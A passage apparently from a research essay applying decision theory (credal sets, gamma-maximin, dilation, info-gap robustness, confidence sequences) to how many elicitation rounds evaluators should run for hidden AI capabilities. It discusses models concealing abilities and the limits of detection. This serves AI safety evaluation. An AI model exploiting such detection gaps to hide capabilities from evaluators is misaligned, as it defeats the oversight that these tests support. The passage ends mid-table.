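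The detection rate of 0.3 is also hard to defend, because it depends on how well the evaluator's methods suit a capability that nobody has yet observed. The cyberattack agents that Kang and colleagues studied also gained less as runs went on. A credal set can include a range of detection rates as well as priors. Lowering the detection rate raises the loss of every plan that involves testing, so gamma-maximin uses the lowest rate in the range and the highest prior.

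The table keeps the highest prior at 0.5. The second and third columns are for a developer that applies safeguards only after finding a hidden capability. The fourth column is for a developer that will also apply them if it finds nothing.

| Lowest detection rate | Rounds if safeguards require a find | Highest expected loss | Best plan if safeguards do not require a find | Upper probability after nine empty rounds |
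|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 17.7 | Up to nine rounds | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 21.1 | Safeguards at once | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 29.2 | Safeguards at once | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 40.7 | Safeguards at once | 0.39 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 50 | Safeguards at once | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | Safeguards at once | 0.50 |

A lower detection rate has two opposite effects on the length of the search. Each round is less likely to find anything, which makes it less valuable. But an empty round is also weaker evidence that the capability is absent, so the evaluator needs more of them before release looks acceptable. As the rate falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the second effect is larger, and the search grows from 9 rounds to 22. At 0.02, a round is worth running only if the probability of the capability is above 0.625. The evaluator starts at 0.5, so it runs none.

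Where the second column shows zero, the developer releases the model with an expected loss of 50, because it has ruled out safeguards and its tests are too weak to help, so the zero is not a sign of safety. If the developer is willing to apply safeguards without first finding the capability, it should do so at any detection rate below about 0.225, where testing has a higher expected loss than the 20 from safeguards.

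### Whether stopping or continuing is ambiguous

Economists have found similar reversals in other stopping problems. *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2001) studies an unemployed worker who accepts the first job offer above a chosen wage. If wages become more spread out but the worker knows their distribution, the worker holds out for a higher wage. If the worker becomes less confident about the distribution, the acceptable wage falls and the search gets shorter, because an accepted job pays a known wage while further search depends on a distribution the worker is less sure of.

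People seem to behave this way in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty* (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2011), subjects searched for high point scores. On average, they stopped sooner and accepted lower scores when they did not know the distribution of scores.

Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, explain why ambiguity sometimes has the opposite effect. They begin with an investor who can pay 145 for a project currently worth 100. The project's value rises or falls by 50% in the first period and again in the second. The investor values a payoff one period away at a fifth of the same payoff today.

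After one rise, the project is worth 150, so investing immediately gains 5. After a second rise it would be worth 225, for a gain of 80. If the probability of a rise is one half, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, which is more than 5, so the investor waits. If the probability could be either one half or one quarter, an investor who plans for the worst case puts the value of waiting at only 4 and invests immediately. Here ambiguity lowers only the value of waiting, so the investor invests sooner.

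The result can change when the payoff from stopping is also ambiguous. In another of their examples, a firm decides whether to leave an industry. It leaves sooner if it becomes less sure of its future profits, but stays longer if it becomes less sure what it could earn elsewhere. When both are ambiguous, the result depends on which effect is larger.

An evaluator can stop testing by releasing the model or by applying safeguards. Only release is ambiguous, because its expected loss without testing ranges from 5 to 50 across the credal set, while safeguards lose 20 under every prior. Raising the upper prior from 0.2 to 0.5 makes release look worse and lengthens the search from five rounds to nine. Raising it beyond 0.65 makes safeguards more attractive than testing. Doubt about the detection rate makes testing look worse and soon ends it if safeguards are available. An evaluator who reports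 greater uncertainty therefore needs to say whether it concerns the model or the tests, and whether the developer would apply safeguards even if testing had found no hidden capability.

### When empty rounds teach nothing

In the last row of the detection-rate table, the detection rate may be zero. The credal set then includes a distribution that gives the capability a probability of 0.5 and no chance of being found in any round. Under this distribution, empty rounds are certain whether the capability is present or absent, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many rounds are run. The distribution that starts at 0.05 with a detection rate of 0.3 falls to 0.002 after nine empty rounds, so testing widens the range without lowering the upper probability.

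If the credal set includes every prior from 0 to 1, the upper end of the range stays at 1 however many rounds find nothing. A prior of exactly 1 never falls, and priors very close to 1 fall too slowly for any fixed number of rounds to lower the upper end. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance. He proposed weaker forms of ignorance, now known as near-ignorance, that still allow learning. A near-ignorant set gives no useful probability for the next outcome, but it restricts beliefs about long-run frequencies enough for observations to change them.

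In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) show that this solution often fails when people cannot observe the variable they care about. Their example is a medical test given to many patients. Nobody can directly observe whether a patient is ill, and the test occasionally gives false positives and false negatives, at known rates. Someone who starts out near-ignorant about how common the illness is remains just as ignorant after any number of results.

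Every possible set of test results has some chance of occurring whatever proportion of people are ill, so no result rules out the extreme distributions, in which nearly everyone or nearly no one is ill. Reducing the error rates does not help unless one of them reaches zero, but with a single ordinary prior, a tiny error rate would make almost no difference.

Their results give a precise answer for a developer that tests a series of models to learn how common a hidden capability is. The answer assumes that there are no false positives and that the developer starts from Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, a widely used near-ignorant set of priors. A find raises the lower probability that the next model has the capability, because only a model with the capability can produce a find. Empty results never bring the upper probability below 1, because a model with the capability can also produce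 them. This expresses mathematically Barnett and Thiergart's argument that evaluations establish only lower bounds.

Piatti and colleagues conclude that statisticians may need models of weak belief that are stronger than near-ignorance. An evaluator likewise has to commit to some limit on the priors and detection rates. A range of priors from 0.05 to 0.5 with a detection rate of 0.3 is such a commitment, which is why nine empty rounds can narrow the range so much.

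The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possible repair, discarding priors that made the observed evidence extremely unlikely. This would remove a prior that gave the capability a probability of 1 and a detection rate of 0.3, because nine empty rounds have a probability of only 4% under that prior. It would not remove the troublesome prior with a detection rate of zero, which gives empty rounds a probability of 1.

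A limit on the probability of an unreachable capability would help more. Suppose that a capability, if present, has at most probability s of being unreachable, and that the detection rate is 0.3 if it is reachable. With an upper prior of 0.5, the nine-round plan has an expected loss of at most 17.7 + 41.3 × s. This stays below the 20 lost to safeguards only if s is below about 0.055. The evaluator therefore needs grounds for believing that the available methods have at least about a 94.5% chance of being able to reach the capability if it is present. More rounds that find nothing cannot provide those grounds. Conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the worst prior that fits a few agreed constraints, also depends on which constraints the evaluator can defend.

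### Keeping to the plan

With a single prior, an evaluator can find the best stopping rule by backward induction. They decide what to do in the last round, use the value of that choice to decide what to do in the round before, and continue back to the start. This method can fail when the evaluator judges choices by their worst-case value over a set of priors. *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) gives a two-step example.

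A process moves up or down at each of two steps. The decision-maker believes that the moves are independent and that the probability of an up move is the same at both steps, either 1/3 or 2/3. Stopping after the first step gives a reward of 3 if the move was up and 1 if it was down. Waiting until the end gives a reward of 6 if the two moves differ and 0 if they are the same.

The decision-maker works backwards from the second move. If the first move was up, waiting yields a payoff only if the next move is down, so the worst case is that an up move has probability 2/3. Waiting is then worth 2, less than the 3 available immediately, so the decision-maker stops. If the first move was down, the worst case is that an up move has probability 1/3. Waiting is again worth 2, which is more than the 1 available immediately, so the decision-maker waits. At the start, the worst case is that an up move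 has probability 1/3, so the whole problem is worth 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 2 = 7/3.

But a decision-maker who commits to waiting until the end can do better. Under both priors, the two moves differ with probability 4/9, so this plan is worth 6 × 4/9 = 8/3. If stopping at the start yielded 2.5, a decision-maker using backward induction would stop, even though committing to wait is worth more. A decision-maker who waited would want to stop after an up move, contrary to the plan.

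The trouble comes from changing the worst case along the way. Backward induction uses a probability of 1/3 for the first move and 2/3 for the second if the first was up, but no prior in the set combines them. Riedel's remedy is to require time-consistency, also called rectangularity. For any two priors in the set and any stopping time, the set must also contain the prior that follows one of them up to that time and the other afterwards. When the only moves are up and down, the set must allow the probability of an up move to take any value in an interval at each step, regardless of its earlier values.

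With this condition, backward induction works again. The decision-maker should stop as soon as stopping is as good as the best continuation. Riedel also proves that the resulting choices match those of someone with a single worst-case prior from the set, although the worst-case prior may differ between problems.

That prior is easy to find when higher outcomes are always better. For example, a driver who wants to park near a destination but does not know how often spaces are free should use the lowest probability in the range. If that probability is one in a hundred, the driver should take the first free space within 68 places of the destination. In more complicated problems, the worst case can change as events unfold, as Riedel (2009) points out in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*.

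The evaluator's credal set does not satisfy time-consistency. It contains priors of 0.05 and 0.5, but no distribution that uses 0.05 to predict the first round and 0.5 from then on. Such a distribution would raise the capability's probability tenfold without any evidence. Riedel's theory also requires the same outcomes to be possible under every prior. A distribution with a detection rate of zero violates this because it makes a find impossible.

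The numerical case, however, avoids the inconsistency because its worst case never changes. An empty round lowers every probability in the range but keeps them in the same order, so the one that started at 0.5 stays the highest. For release, and for every plan of up to 23 further rounds, the loss is greater if the capability is present, so the highest probability is the worst case at every step. An evaluator using gamma-maximin therefore makes the same choices as someone with a single prior of 0.5, who has no reason to abandon the nine-round plan.

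Adding all the combined priors that Riedel's condition requires would not change the answer either. The developer loses 20 after a find. In this case, the expected loss after an empty round is less than 20, even under the highest remaining prior. The worst prediction for the next round is therefore the one that makes a find most likely, which comes from the same prior of 0.5.

The problem can return if the rule changes slightly. Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, study a decision-maker who takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, with more weight on the worst case the more they dislike ambiguity. They note that this decision-maker can be inconsistent even when the set of priors meets Riedel's condition.

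Suppose the evaluator in the numerical case gives the worst case a weight of 0.3 and the best case 0.7. Before testing, these weights are equivalent to a prior of 0.185, and the best plan is five rounds. After five rounds that find nothing, the highest and lowest priors have fallen to 0.144 and 0.009. Their weighted average, 0.049, is above the stopping threshold of 0.042, so the evaluator now wants a sixth round. Huang and Yu's remedy is consistent planning, in which people predict their later choices and plan around them from the start. Registering the number of rounds in advance is simpler if the developer can be held to it.

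### When free evidence makes the decision worse

An observation can also widen the range of probabilities, whatever its result. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines this effect, called dilation, as occurring when every possible result gives a wider interval that contains the original one.

As an original example, suppose an evaluator has good evidence for a prior of exactly 0.2 that a model has a hidden capability. A new probe of the model's internals gives a reading of A or B. One reading always goes with the capability and the other with its absence, but nobody knows which. The probability that A is the reading that indicates the capability is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, whether or not the model has the capability.

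If that probability is 0.9, a reading of A raises the probability of the capability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. If it is 0.1, the same reading lowers the probability to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or 0.03. A reading of B gives 0.03 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The evaluator therefore knows in advance that either reading will turn an exact 0.2 into a range from 0.03 to 0.69.

Seeing the probe's reading makes the decision worse. Without the probe, the best plan is up to five rounds of testing, with an expected loss of 11.2. After either reading, the upper probability is above 0.65, so the best choice under gamma-maximin is to apply safeguards immediately, with a loss of 20. An evaluator who foresaw this would accept up to 8.8 in additional loss to avoid seeing the reading, even if taking the reading added no loss itself.

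Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with a familiar result: under a single prior, free information before a final decision never increases expected loss. The result holds for each distribution in the example. If A were known to be the warning sign with probability 0.9, the reading would cut the expected loss from 11.2 to 7.2. If the probability were 0.5, the reading would be useless but harmless. The harm comes from taking a new worst case after each reading. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes a similar problem in which an observation makes a known probability unknown, and finds that ignoring the observation can work much better than using it.

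*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores other ways to update, which can narrow the range where Bayes' theorem would widen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this widening, called dilation, is less strange than it looks, because the interval leaves out part of what the evaluator believes. Readings A and B lead to the same interval but to different sets of distributions, because the distributions that treat A as a warning treat B as reassurance.

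For an evaluator who chooses a complete plan before seeing the probe's reading, the best plan is to ignore the probe and run up to five rounds of elicitation. This plan has an expected loss of 11.2 under every distribution in the set. No plan can guarantee a lower loss, because the set includes a distribution under which the reading is uninformative. This remains the best plan until somebody tests the probe on models whose capabilities are already known and learns which reading is the warning.

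Ordinary elicitation rounds with a known detection rate do not cause dilation. A find raises every prior to 1, and an empty round lowers every prior. Ambiguous evidence can cause it, such as a sudden refusal or an unusually poor score, which could come from either a weak model or one hiding its ability.

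## Info-gap robustness and tolerating error in a best estimate

To use a credal set, an evaluator has to set bounds on the probabilities. Some evaluators have only one best estimate, perhaps a detection rate from trials on older models, and suspect that it is wrong without knowing by how much. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, developed info-gap theory for people in this position. In *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (2016), he defines an info-gap as the disparity between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. He asks how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable, whereas a maximin decision-maker asks how bad the result could be.

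### A loss, a requirement and a widening set

*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) applies info-gap theory to pollution cleanup and lists the theory's three components. In elicitation, these are a model of the loss from each plan, a requirement that the loss must meet, and a family of sets that widen around the best estimate.

Each set contains the values that the evaluator is prepared to consider at a given horizon of uncertainty, h. At h = 0 the set contains only the best estimate. As h grows, each set contains all the smaller ones, and the theory puts no upper limit on h. *Decision making under uncertainty in energy systems* (2019) uses a common version in which h is a proportional error. For an estimated detection rate of 0.3, the set runs from 0.27 to 0.33 at h = 0.1, and from 0.15 to 0.45 at h = 0.5. The definition of robustness is then

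robustness of a plan = the largest h for which the plan meets the requirement at every value in the set

The evaluator chooses the plan with the greatest robustness. This differs from minimising expected loss, because the evaluator gives up some performance at the best estimate in order to tolerate larger errors in it. Ben-Haim calls this approach robust satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for seeking a result that is good enough. A plan has no robustness if the requirement equals the loss that the best estimate predicts, since the slightest adverse error would make the plan miss the requirement. The plan can tolerate larger errors if the evaluator loosens the requirement.

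### Six rounds instead of five

The calculations for elicitation in this section are original. Take a prior of 0.2 and an estimated detection rate of 0.3, and suppose the evaluator commits to a fixed number of rounds, k, and pays for all of them. The expected loss is

4 + 16 × (1 − q)^k + k

The 4 is the expected loss from safeguards on a model that has the capability (0.2 × 20), which testing cannot avoid. The 16 is the additional expected loss from missing the capability (0.2 × 80). Suppose the developer requires the total expected loss to be at most 16, so that 16 × (1 − q)^k + k must be at most 12. At this prior, immediate safeguards and untested release each have an expected loss of 20, so testing must improve on both by at least 4.

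Only overestimates of the detection rate matter, because a higher rate always lowers the loss. The lowest rate at which k rounds still meet the requirement is

1 − ((12 − k) / 16)^(1/k)

For six rounds, this is 1 − 0.375^(1/6), or about 0.151. The true rate can therefore be about 50% below the estimate of 0.3. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of rounds and for requirements of 9 and 14.

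| Rounds | Avoidable loss at the best estimate | Tolerated error, requirement 9 | Tolerated error, requirement 12 | Tolerated error, requirement 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | Fails | Fails | 37.5% |
| 2 | 9.8 | Fails | 30.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 8.5 | 7.0% | 41.8% | 60.9% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 15.9% | 47.0% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 19.3% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| 6 | 7.9 | 18.8% | 49.7% | 63.6% |
| 7 | 8.3 | 14.3% | 49.0% | 62.9% |
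| 8 | 8.9 | 2.4% | 47.0% | 61.5% |
| 9 | 9.6 | Fails | 43.4% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 10.5 | Fails | 37.4% | 56.9% |

The best estimate alone favours five rounds. Robustness is greatest at five rounds for requirements of 9 and 14, and at six for a requirement of 12. The differences between the most robust choices are tiny, and under a requirement of 12 anything from four to eight rounds tolerates an error of about 47% or more. If the evaluator stopped at the first find, as in earlier calculations, the tolerance would rise to about 53% and seven rounds would be slightly more robust than six.

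The closest published precedent comes from ecology. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* (Rout, Thompson and McCarthy, 2009) uses info-gap theory to decide how many surveys in a row must find nothing before managers declare a species gone. It concludes that when the probability that the species is still present is uncertain, managers should run at least the number of surveys that minimises expected cost.

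Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a persistent critic of the theory, disputed this in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) and gave a counterexample. He added that if the estimate is so poor that managers should ignore it, the most robust choice is the smallest number of surveys. Each survey uses part of the budget, and without the estimate nothing in the model links more surveys to a lower probability of presence.

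Loosening the requirement has a similar effect in elicitation. If the developer accepts an avoidable loss of 15, the most robust number of rounds falls to four. At 16 it falls to zero, because releasing the model untested then meets the requirement whatever the detection rate. Immediate safeguards also meet it, and would still do so if the prior were wrong. The answer of five or six rounds therefore depends on a requirement strict enough to rule out both options, so whoever sets the requirement strongly influences whether any testing happens.

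### Choosing between a new method and a familiar one

A change of requirement can also reverse a choice between methods. Ben-Haim's example is a hole drilled in a metal plate, where stress concentrates at the edge. An unpolished hole has a predicted stress factor of 2.0, but blemishes make the prediction unreliable. A polished hole has a worse predicted factor, 2.9, but the prediction is less uncertain. The unpolished hole tolerates more error if the factor must stay below 3.3. The polished hole tolerates more if the engineer can accept a higher factor, although an engineer who looked only at predictions would still choose the unpolished one.

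Suppose an evaluator estimates that a familiar elicitation method has a detection rate of 0.3 and a new one has a rate of 0.5. Both cost 1 per round, but the evaluator thinks the new method's estimate could be off by twice the percentage that the familiar method's could. If the loss must not exceed 9, the new method is more robust (h = 0.26 against 0.19). If the limit is 12, the familiar method is more robust (h = 0.50 against 0.35). The two are equally robust at a limit of about 9.8. A developer that needs a very low loss should therefore use the new method, while one that can accept a higher loss should keep using the familiar one.

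### The link to gamma-maximin

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, compared info-gap theory with rules that use sets of probabilities. In their problem, which closely resembles elicitation, customs officers must decide how many animals in a herd of 250 to test without knowing how likely an animal is to be infected. A missed infection costs 10 million units. If the officers require an expected loss of at most 3 million, the info-gap answer is to test ten animals, which meets the requirement for any infection probability up to about 0.0015. A Bayesian analysis with an average infection probability of 0.0016 also gives ten.

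They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the info-gap choice is the same as the gamma-maximin choice for a set of matching width. The main condition is that the best achievable worst-case loss rises as the set widens. In the numerical case, an evaluator who keeps the prior at 0.2 and applies gamma-maximin to detection rates from 0.151 to 0.449 also runs six rounds, with a worst-case avoidable loss of exactly 12. An evaluator using gamma-maximin fixes the range and finds the loss, while one using info-gap theory fixes the acceptable loss and finds the range.

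When the condition fails, the rules can rank options differently. Troffaes and Gosling describe two options that both lose nothing while the error is small, but one can tolerate twice as large an error as the other before it loses anything. Gamma-maximin applied to a narrow range ranks them equally. Info-gap theory ranks the more tolerant option higher, and Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would too.

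### Sniedovich's objection

Ben-Haim presented info-gap theory as radically different from earlier theories. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proved that it is a case of maximin. His proof amounts to a game in which the decision-maker names a plan and a tolerance h, and an opponent then picks the worst value within that tolerance. The decision-maker scores h if the plan still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. Maximising the worst score gives exactly the info-gap answer. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich also identifies info-gap robustness with an older measure, the radius of stability.

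Sniedovich's more damaging point is that this maximin is local. It considers only the worst case among values near the estimate, but under severe uncertainty the estimate may be a poor guide to the true value. He proves that widening the total range of possible values does not change the answer, provided the range already extends a little beyond the tolerated set. He concludes that the theory "cannot have it both ways", since robustness near the estimate may mean nothing unless the estimate is good, in which case the uncertainty is not severe.

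The numerical case confirms the theorem, but the result is uncomfortable. With a requirement of 12, the answer is six rounds and a tolerance of 50% whether the evaluator believes the detection rate is between 0.1 and 0.5 or thinks it could be anything from 0 to 1. The second range includes a detection rate of zero, which means the capability is unreachable. Adding that state could end testing altogether under maximin and minimax regret, but it doesn't change the info-gap answer.

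If the capability is unreachable when present, six rounds have an avoidable loss of 16 + 6 = 22, well above the requirement, and more rounds raise the loss further. A plan that ends in ordinary release can tolerate a rate of zero only if the requirement is at least 16, and at exactly 16 only untested release qualifies.

Sniedovich also objects that the answer can change with the estimate. In his example, an investor splits money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the investor puts 60% in the first asset. If both are 20, the investor splits the money evenly, with almost twice the robustness. An investor who regards both pairs of estimates as guesses has no reason to prefer one.

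This problem only partly applies to elicitation when the detection rate is the only uncertain quantity. Six rounds meet the requirement of 12 down to a detection rate of 0.151, lower than for any other number of rounds, so six is the most robust choice for every estimate above 0.151. But the reported tolerance still depends on the estimate, and is 25% for an estimate of 0.2, 50% for 0.3 and 70% for 0.5. A developer can therefore make the same plan look far more robust by assuming a higher detection rate.

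### Ben-Haim's replies

In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim argues that maximin and info-gap theory suit people with different information. Maximin requires a meaningful worst case. An analyst using info-gap theory can still ask how much error a plan can tolerate when nobody can say where extreme possibilities end and negligible ones begin. He also shows that a maximin analyst and an info-gap analyst who agree on how large the error could be may still choose different plans, if the info-gap analyst needs a better result than the maximin plan can guarantee.

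Both sides have a point about maximin. Sniedovich's proof is sound, but it uses the tolerated error as the payoff rather than the loss, so it doesn't show that ordinary maximin on losses would give the same advice. Ben-Haim's distinction is less helpful in elicitation than in fields like long-range climate modelling, because a detection rate can't fall below zero, which makes the worst case easy to state. That worst case is also a serious possibility, given evidence that capabilities sometimes stay hidden until somebody invents a new method.

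Ben-Haim also denies that the theory is local. He writes that confidence is warranted only near the estimate if the robustness is small, but over a wide domain if it is large. The analyst has to judge whether it is small or large. On this view, the result for six rounds already shows the plan's limit, since it gives 0.151 as the rate below which the plan fails. An evaluator who thinks the rate could be zero can see that the plan gives no protection in that case. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the theory does not settle the hardest judgment, which is whether a robustness of 50% is enough.

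Ben-Haim's strongest reply is that a more robust plan is often also more likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the probabilities. This is exactly true in the numerical case. Six rounds succeed at every detection rate at which any other number of rounds succeeds, so no distribution of detection rates could make another number more likely to meet the requirement. Ben-Haim acknowledges that the decision-maker will not learn how high that likelihood is. If there is a 40% chance that the capability, if present, is unreachable, six rounds will miss the requirement at least 40% of the time, though no other testing plan would be more likely to meet it.

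The option most likely to meet a requirement does not necessarily keep losses low, because avoidable losses of 12.1 and 22 both count equally as failures. In *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions*, McCarthy (2014) makes a related point about maximising the chance of an acceptable cost. He doubts that managers are indifferent to how far a cost falls above or below a threshold.

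### What other researchers concluded

McCarthy's assessment of info-gap theory is useful because he co-wrote the eradication paper and several others that used the theory, and later came to agree with its critics. His 2014 review applies several decision rules to one problem, how long to search a site for an invasive species. For info-gap theory, he allows for error in the estimates of both the detection rate and the cost of missing the species. The most robust search effort then depends on the initial estimates, on how fast the range for one quantity widens relative to the other, and on whether the upper limits grow by addition or multiplication.

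He argues that choosing a centre and a pattern of widening is much like choosing a median and a probability distribution, so someone with no basis for choosing a median and distribution also has no basis for choosing a centre and pattern of widening. He writes that info-gap "does not appear to solve the problem that it purports to", though he still finds it helpful for studying variation around an estimate.

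In elicitation, the prior of 0.2 can be used to test this, since it is at least as doubtful as the detection rate. If both can be wrong by the same percentage, the most robust number of rounds is seven, but the tolerance falls from 50% to 29%, so the plan allows for priors only up to 0.26. If the error in the prior can grow twice as fast as the error in the detection rate, seven is still the most robust number and the tolerance is 21%. The number of rounds is therefore fairly stable, but the tolerance depends heavily on a choice that the evaluator may be unable to defend. At a prior of 0.5, no fixed number of rounds would keep the total expected loss within 16, even with a detection rate of 0.3.

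Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed the method's use in ecology and advised against using it by default. Their concerns were its sensitivity to initial estimates, its restriction to analysis around those estimates, its arbitrary error models and the informal way users bring in plausibility. The last concern applies to the judgment that Ben-Haim leaves to the analyst. An evaluator who calls a 50% tolerance sufficient because larger errors are implausible is making a claim about likelihood, which the theory was meant to avoid.

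Hayes and colleagues also found that ecological studies nearly always examined errors in a model's parameters but not in its structure. Ignoring structural errors is dangerous in elicitation too, where Kang and colleagues found that agents gained much less from later turns than from earlier ones. Suppose the detection rate is 0.3 in the first round, as estimated, but halves with every further round. Six rounds then have an avoidable loss of 14.2, which exceeds the maximum of 12, while two or three rounds would have met the requirement. The 50% tolerance covers only a detection rate that is wrong by the same amount in every round.

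The conservation scientist Mark Burgman has offered a more modest defence, which Sniedovich quotes and disputes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008). Burgman argues that managers eventually have to settle on a decision, however they reached it, and then want to know how much error in the underlying estimate the decision can tolerate. Sniedovich replies that published studies in the field use the theory to find decisions under severe uncertainty, not to check decisions already made. His objection applies to those studies, not to using the theory as a check. Researchers have continued to use the theory to choose plans. *Info-gap theory to determine cost-effective eradication of invasive species* (Liu, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), for example, applies it to eradication campaigns in which detection is unpredictable.

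### Using it in elicitation

Burgman's use suits an evaluator best. An evaluator who has chosen five rounds by the single-prior rule can calculate how low the detection rate could be before the plan breaks a limit that a board or regulator has already set. With a limit of 12, the rate could be as low as 0.152. The evaluator can then compare this figure with evidence, such as the rate at which rounds recover planted capabilities in similar models. If that rate stays between 0.25 and 0.4 across many trials, and does not fall in later rounds, the margin is reassuring for capabilities hidden in a similar way.

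The method is falsely reassuring when the estimate of 0.3 is a guess, or when the evaluator has no argument against a detection rate of zero. In the second case, the evaluator needs either evidence about what attackers could elicit or the safeguards, whose loss of 20 does not depend on the detection rate. It would also help if evaluators reported the lowest detection rate a plan tolerates instead of the percentage error it tolerates. "Fails below 0.151" stays the same when a developer raises its estimate, and readers can see from it that the plan does not cover a capability that elicitation cannot reach.

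## Bounds that need no prior on capability

Every rule so far needed a detection rate from outside the test, whether as a fixed figure, a range or a best estimate. An evaluator can also put an upper limit on a success rate from the test results alone, without a prior on whether the model has the capability. The limit applies to one protocol, which is a fixed combination of model version, prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring. The evaluator can know that success rate very precisely and still not know whether another protocol would reveal more capability.

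The same distinction applies to medical trials. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. For example, if a trial never tested patients' hearing, enrolling more patients would not make up for the missing test.

The calculations about elicitation in this section are original unless a source is named with them.

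### What repeated failure rules out

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* and use it to plan small medical trials. Their example is a cancer drug that causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

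For more than about 30 attempts, the 95% bound is close to 3/n. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. In the numerical case, nine empty rounds give a bound of 28%, just enough to rule out the assumed detection rate of 30%. Ruling out that rate takes seven empty rounds at 90% confidence and 13 at 99%. The formula includes neither the cost of a round nor the loss from a missed capability, so whoever chooses the rate and the confidence level has to take both into account.

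The 95% describes how often the procedure detects a model that succeeds 1% of the time. If an evaluator tests many such models, about 5% of them will fail all 299 attempts and be cleared. The share of cleared models that are dangerous also depends on how common the capability is. If 50 of 100 models have it at a 1% success rate, about 5% of the cleared models will be dangerous. If 95 of them have it, nearly half will be. The bound needs no prior because it doesn't estimate this share, which a board might want to know.

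Attempts must also be independent. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 30 tasks ten times and sees 300 failures. If the model either always or never solves a given task, repeating it adds no information. The evaluator can then conclude only that the model can solve fewer than about 9.5% of tasks like these, not fewer than 1%, as 300 independent failures would imply.

A rate of 1% may sound safe, but attackers can try repeatedly too, and 100 attempts at that rate succeed at least once 63% of the time. The evaluator can allow for this without knowing the rate. Suppose the testers make r times as many attempts as all the attackers together, under the same protocol. If x is the chance that the attackers fail every time, the chance that the testers fail every time and the attackers then succeed is x^r × (1 − x). This is never more than

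(r / (r + 1))^r / (r + 1)

If the testers make as much effort as the attackers, the limit is 25%, and if they make seven times as much, it is 4.9%. A regulator might want a stronger guarantee, because this limit covers all cases, including those in which the testers find the capability first. To be 95% confident that attackers have less than a 5% chance of success against a model that has already passed, the testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the attackers. That is feasible if the attackers are a few amateurs, but not if they include everyone who might download a model's weights.

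### Checking the results along the way

The usual 95% guarantee assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance. Evaluators often look at the results as they arrive and stop when the results seem clear, which makes a false conclusion more likely. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the error rates for repeatedly testing for a difference between two equally good treatments at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with five looks at the data, 19% with ten, and 37% with 100, and a false alarm is certain with unlimited looks.

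A search that ends at the first success is an exception, because the evaluator can check the upper bound after every attempt and stop at any point without correcting it. The bound falls with each failure, so it can drop below the true rate only once. If the true rate is 1%, this happens at the 299th failure, and at most 5% of such searches get that far.

The exception no longer holds if testing continues after a success, perhaps because the evaluator suspects a scoring error or because the threshold of concern is a rate rather than a single event. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1% and the evaluator wants to show that it is lower. The ordinary 95% bound excludes 1% after 299 attempts with no successes, 473 with one, or 628 with two. An evaluator who is willing to stop at any of these three points will wrongly exclude 1% about 9.3% of the time, and adding more stopping points of this kind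 raises that error rate further.

A confidence sequence fixes this. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, such that with at least the stated probability they all contain the true value. The evaluator can then stop at any time and for any reason. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but the paper's best version stays less than twice as wide across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude.

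An evaluator can build such a sequence with an imaginary betting game. For each possible success rate, a gambler starts with 1 unit of capital and bets against that rate at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the rate is true, the gambler's capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts. The evaluator discards a rate once the capital of the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units, and the remaining rates form the interval.

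*A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests* (Ding, Gandy and Hahn, 2016) uses an older construction by the statistician Herbert Robbins. After n attempts without success, it rules out a success rate p at the 95% level once (n + 1) × (1 − p)^n is 0.05 or less. The table compares this with the ordinary bound.

| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed, 95% confidence | Failures needed, 99% confidence | Failures needed with Robbins's sequence, 95% confidence |
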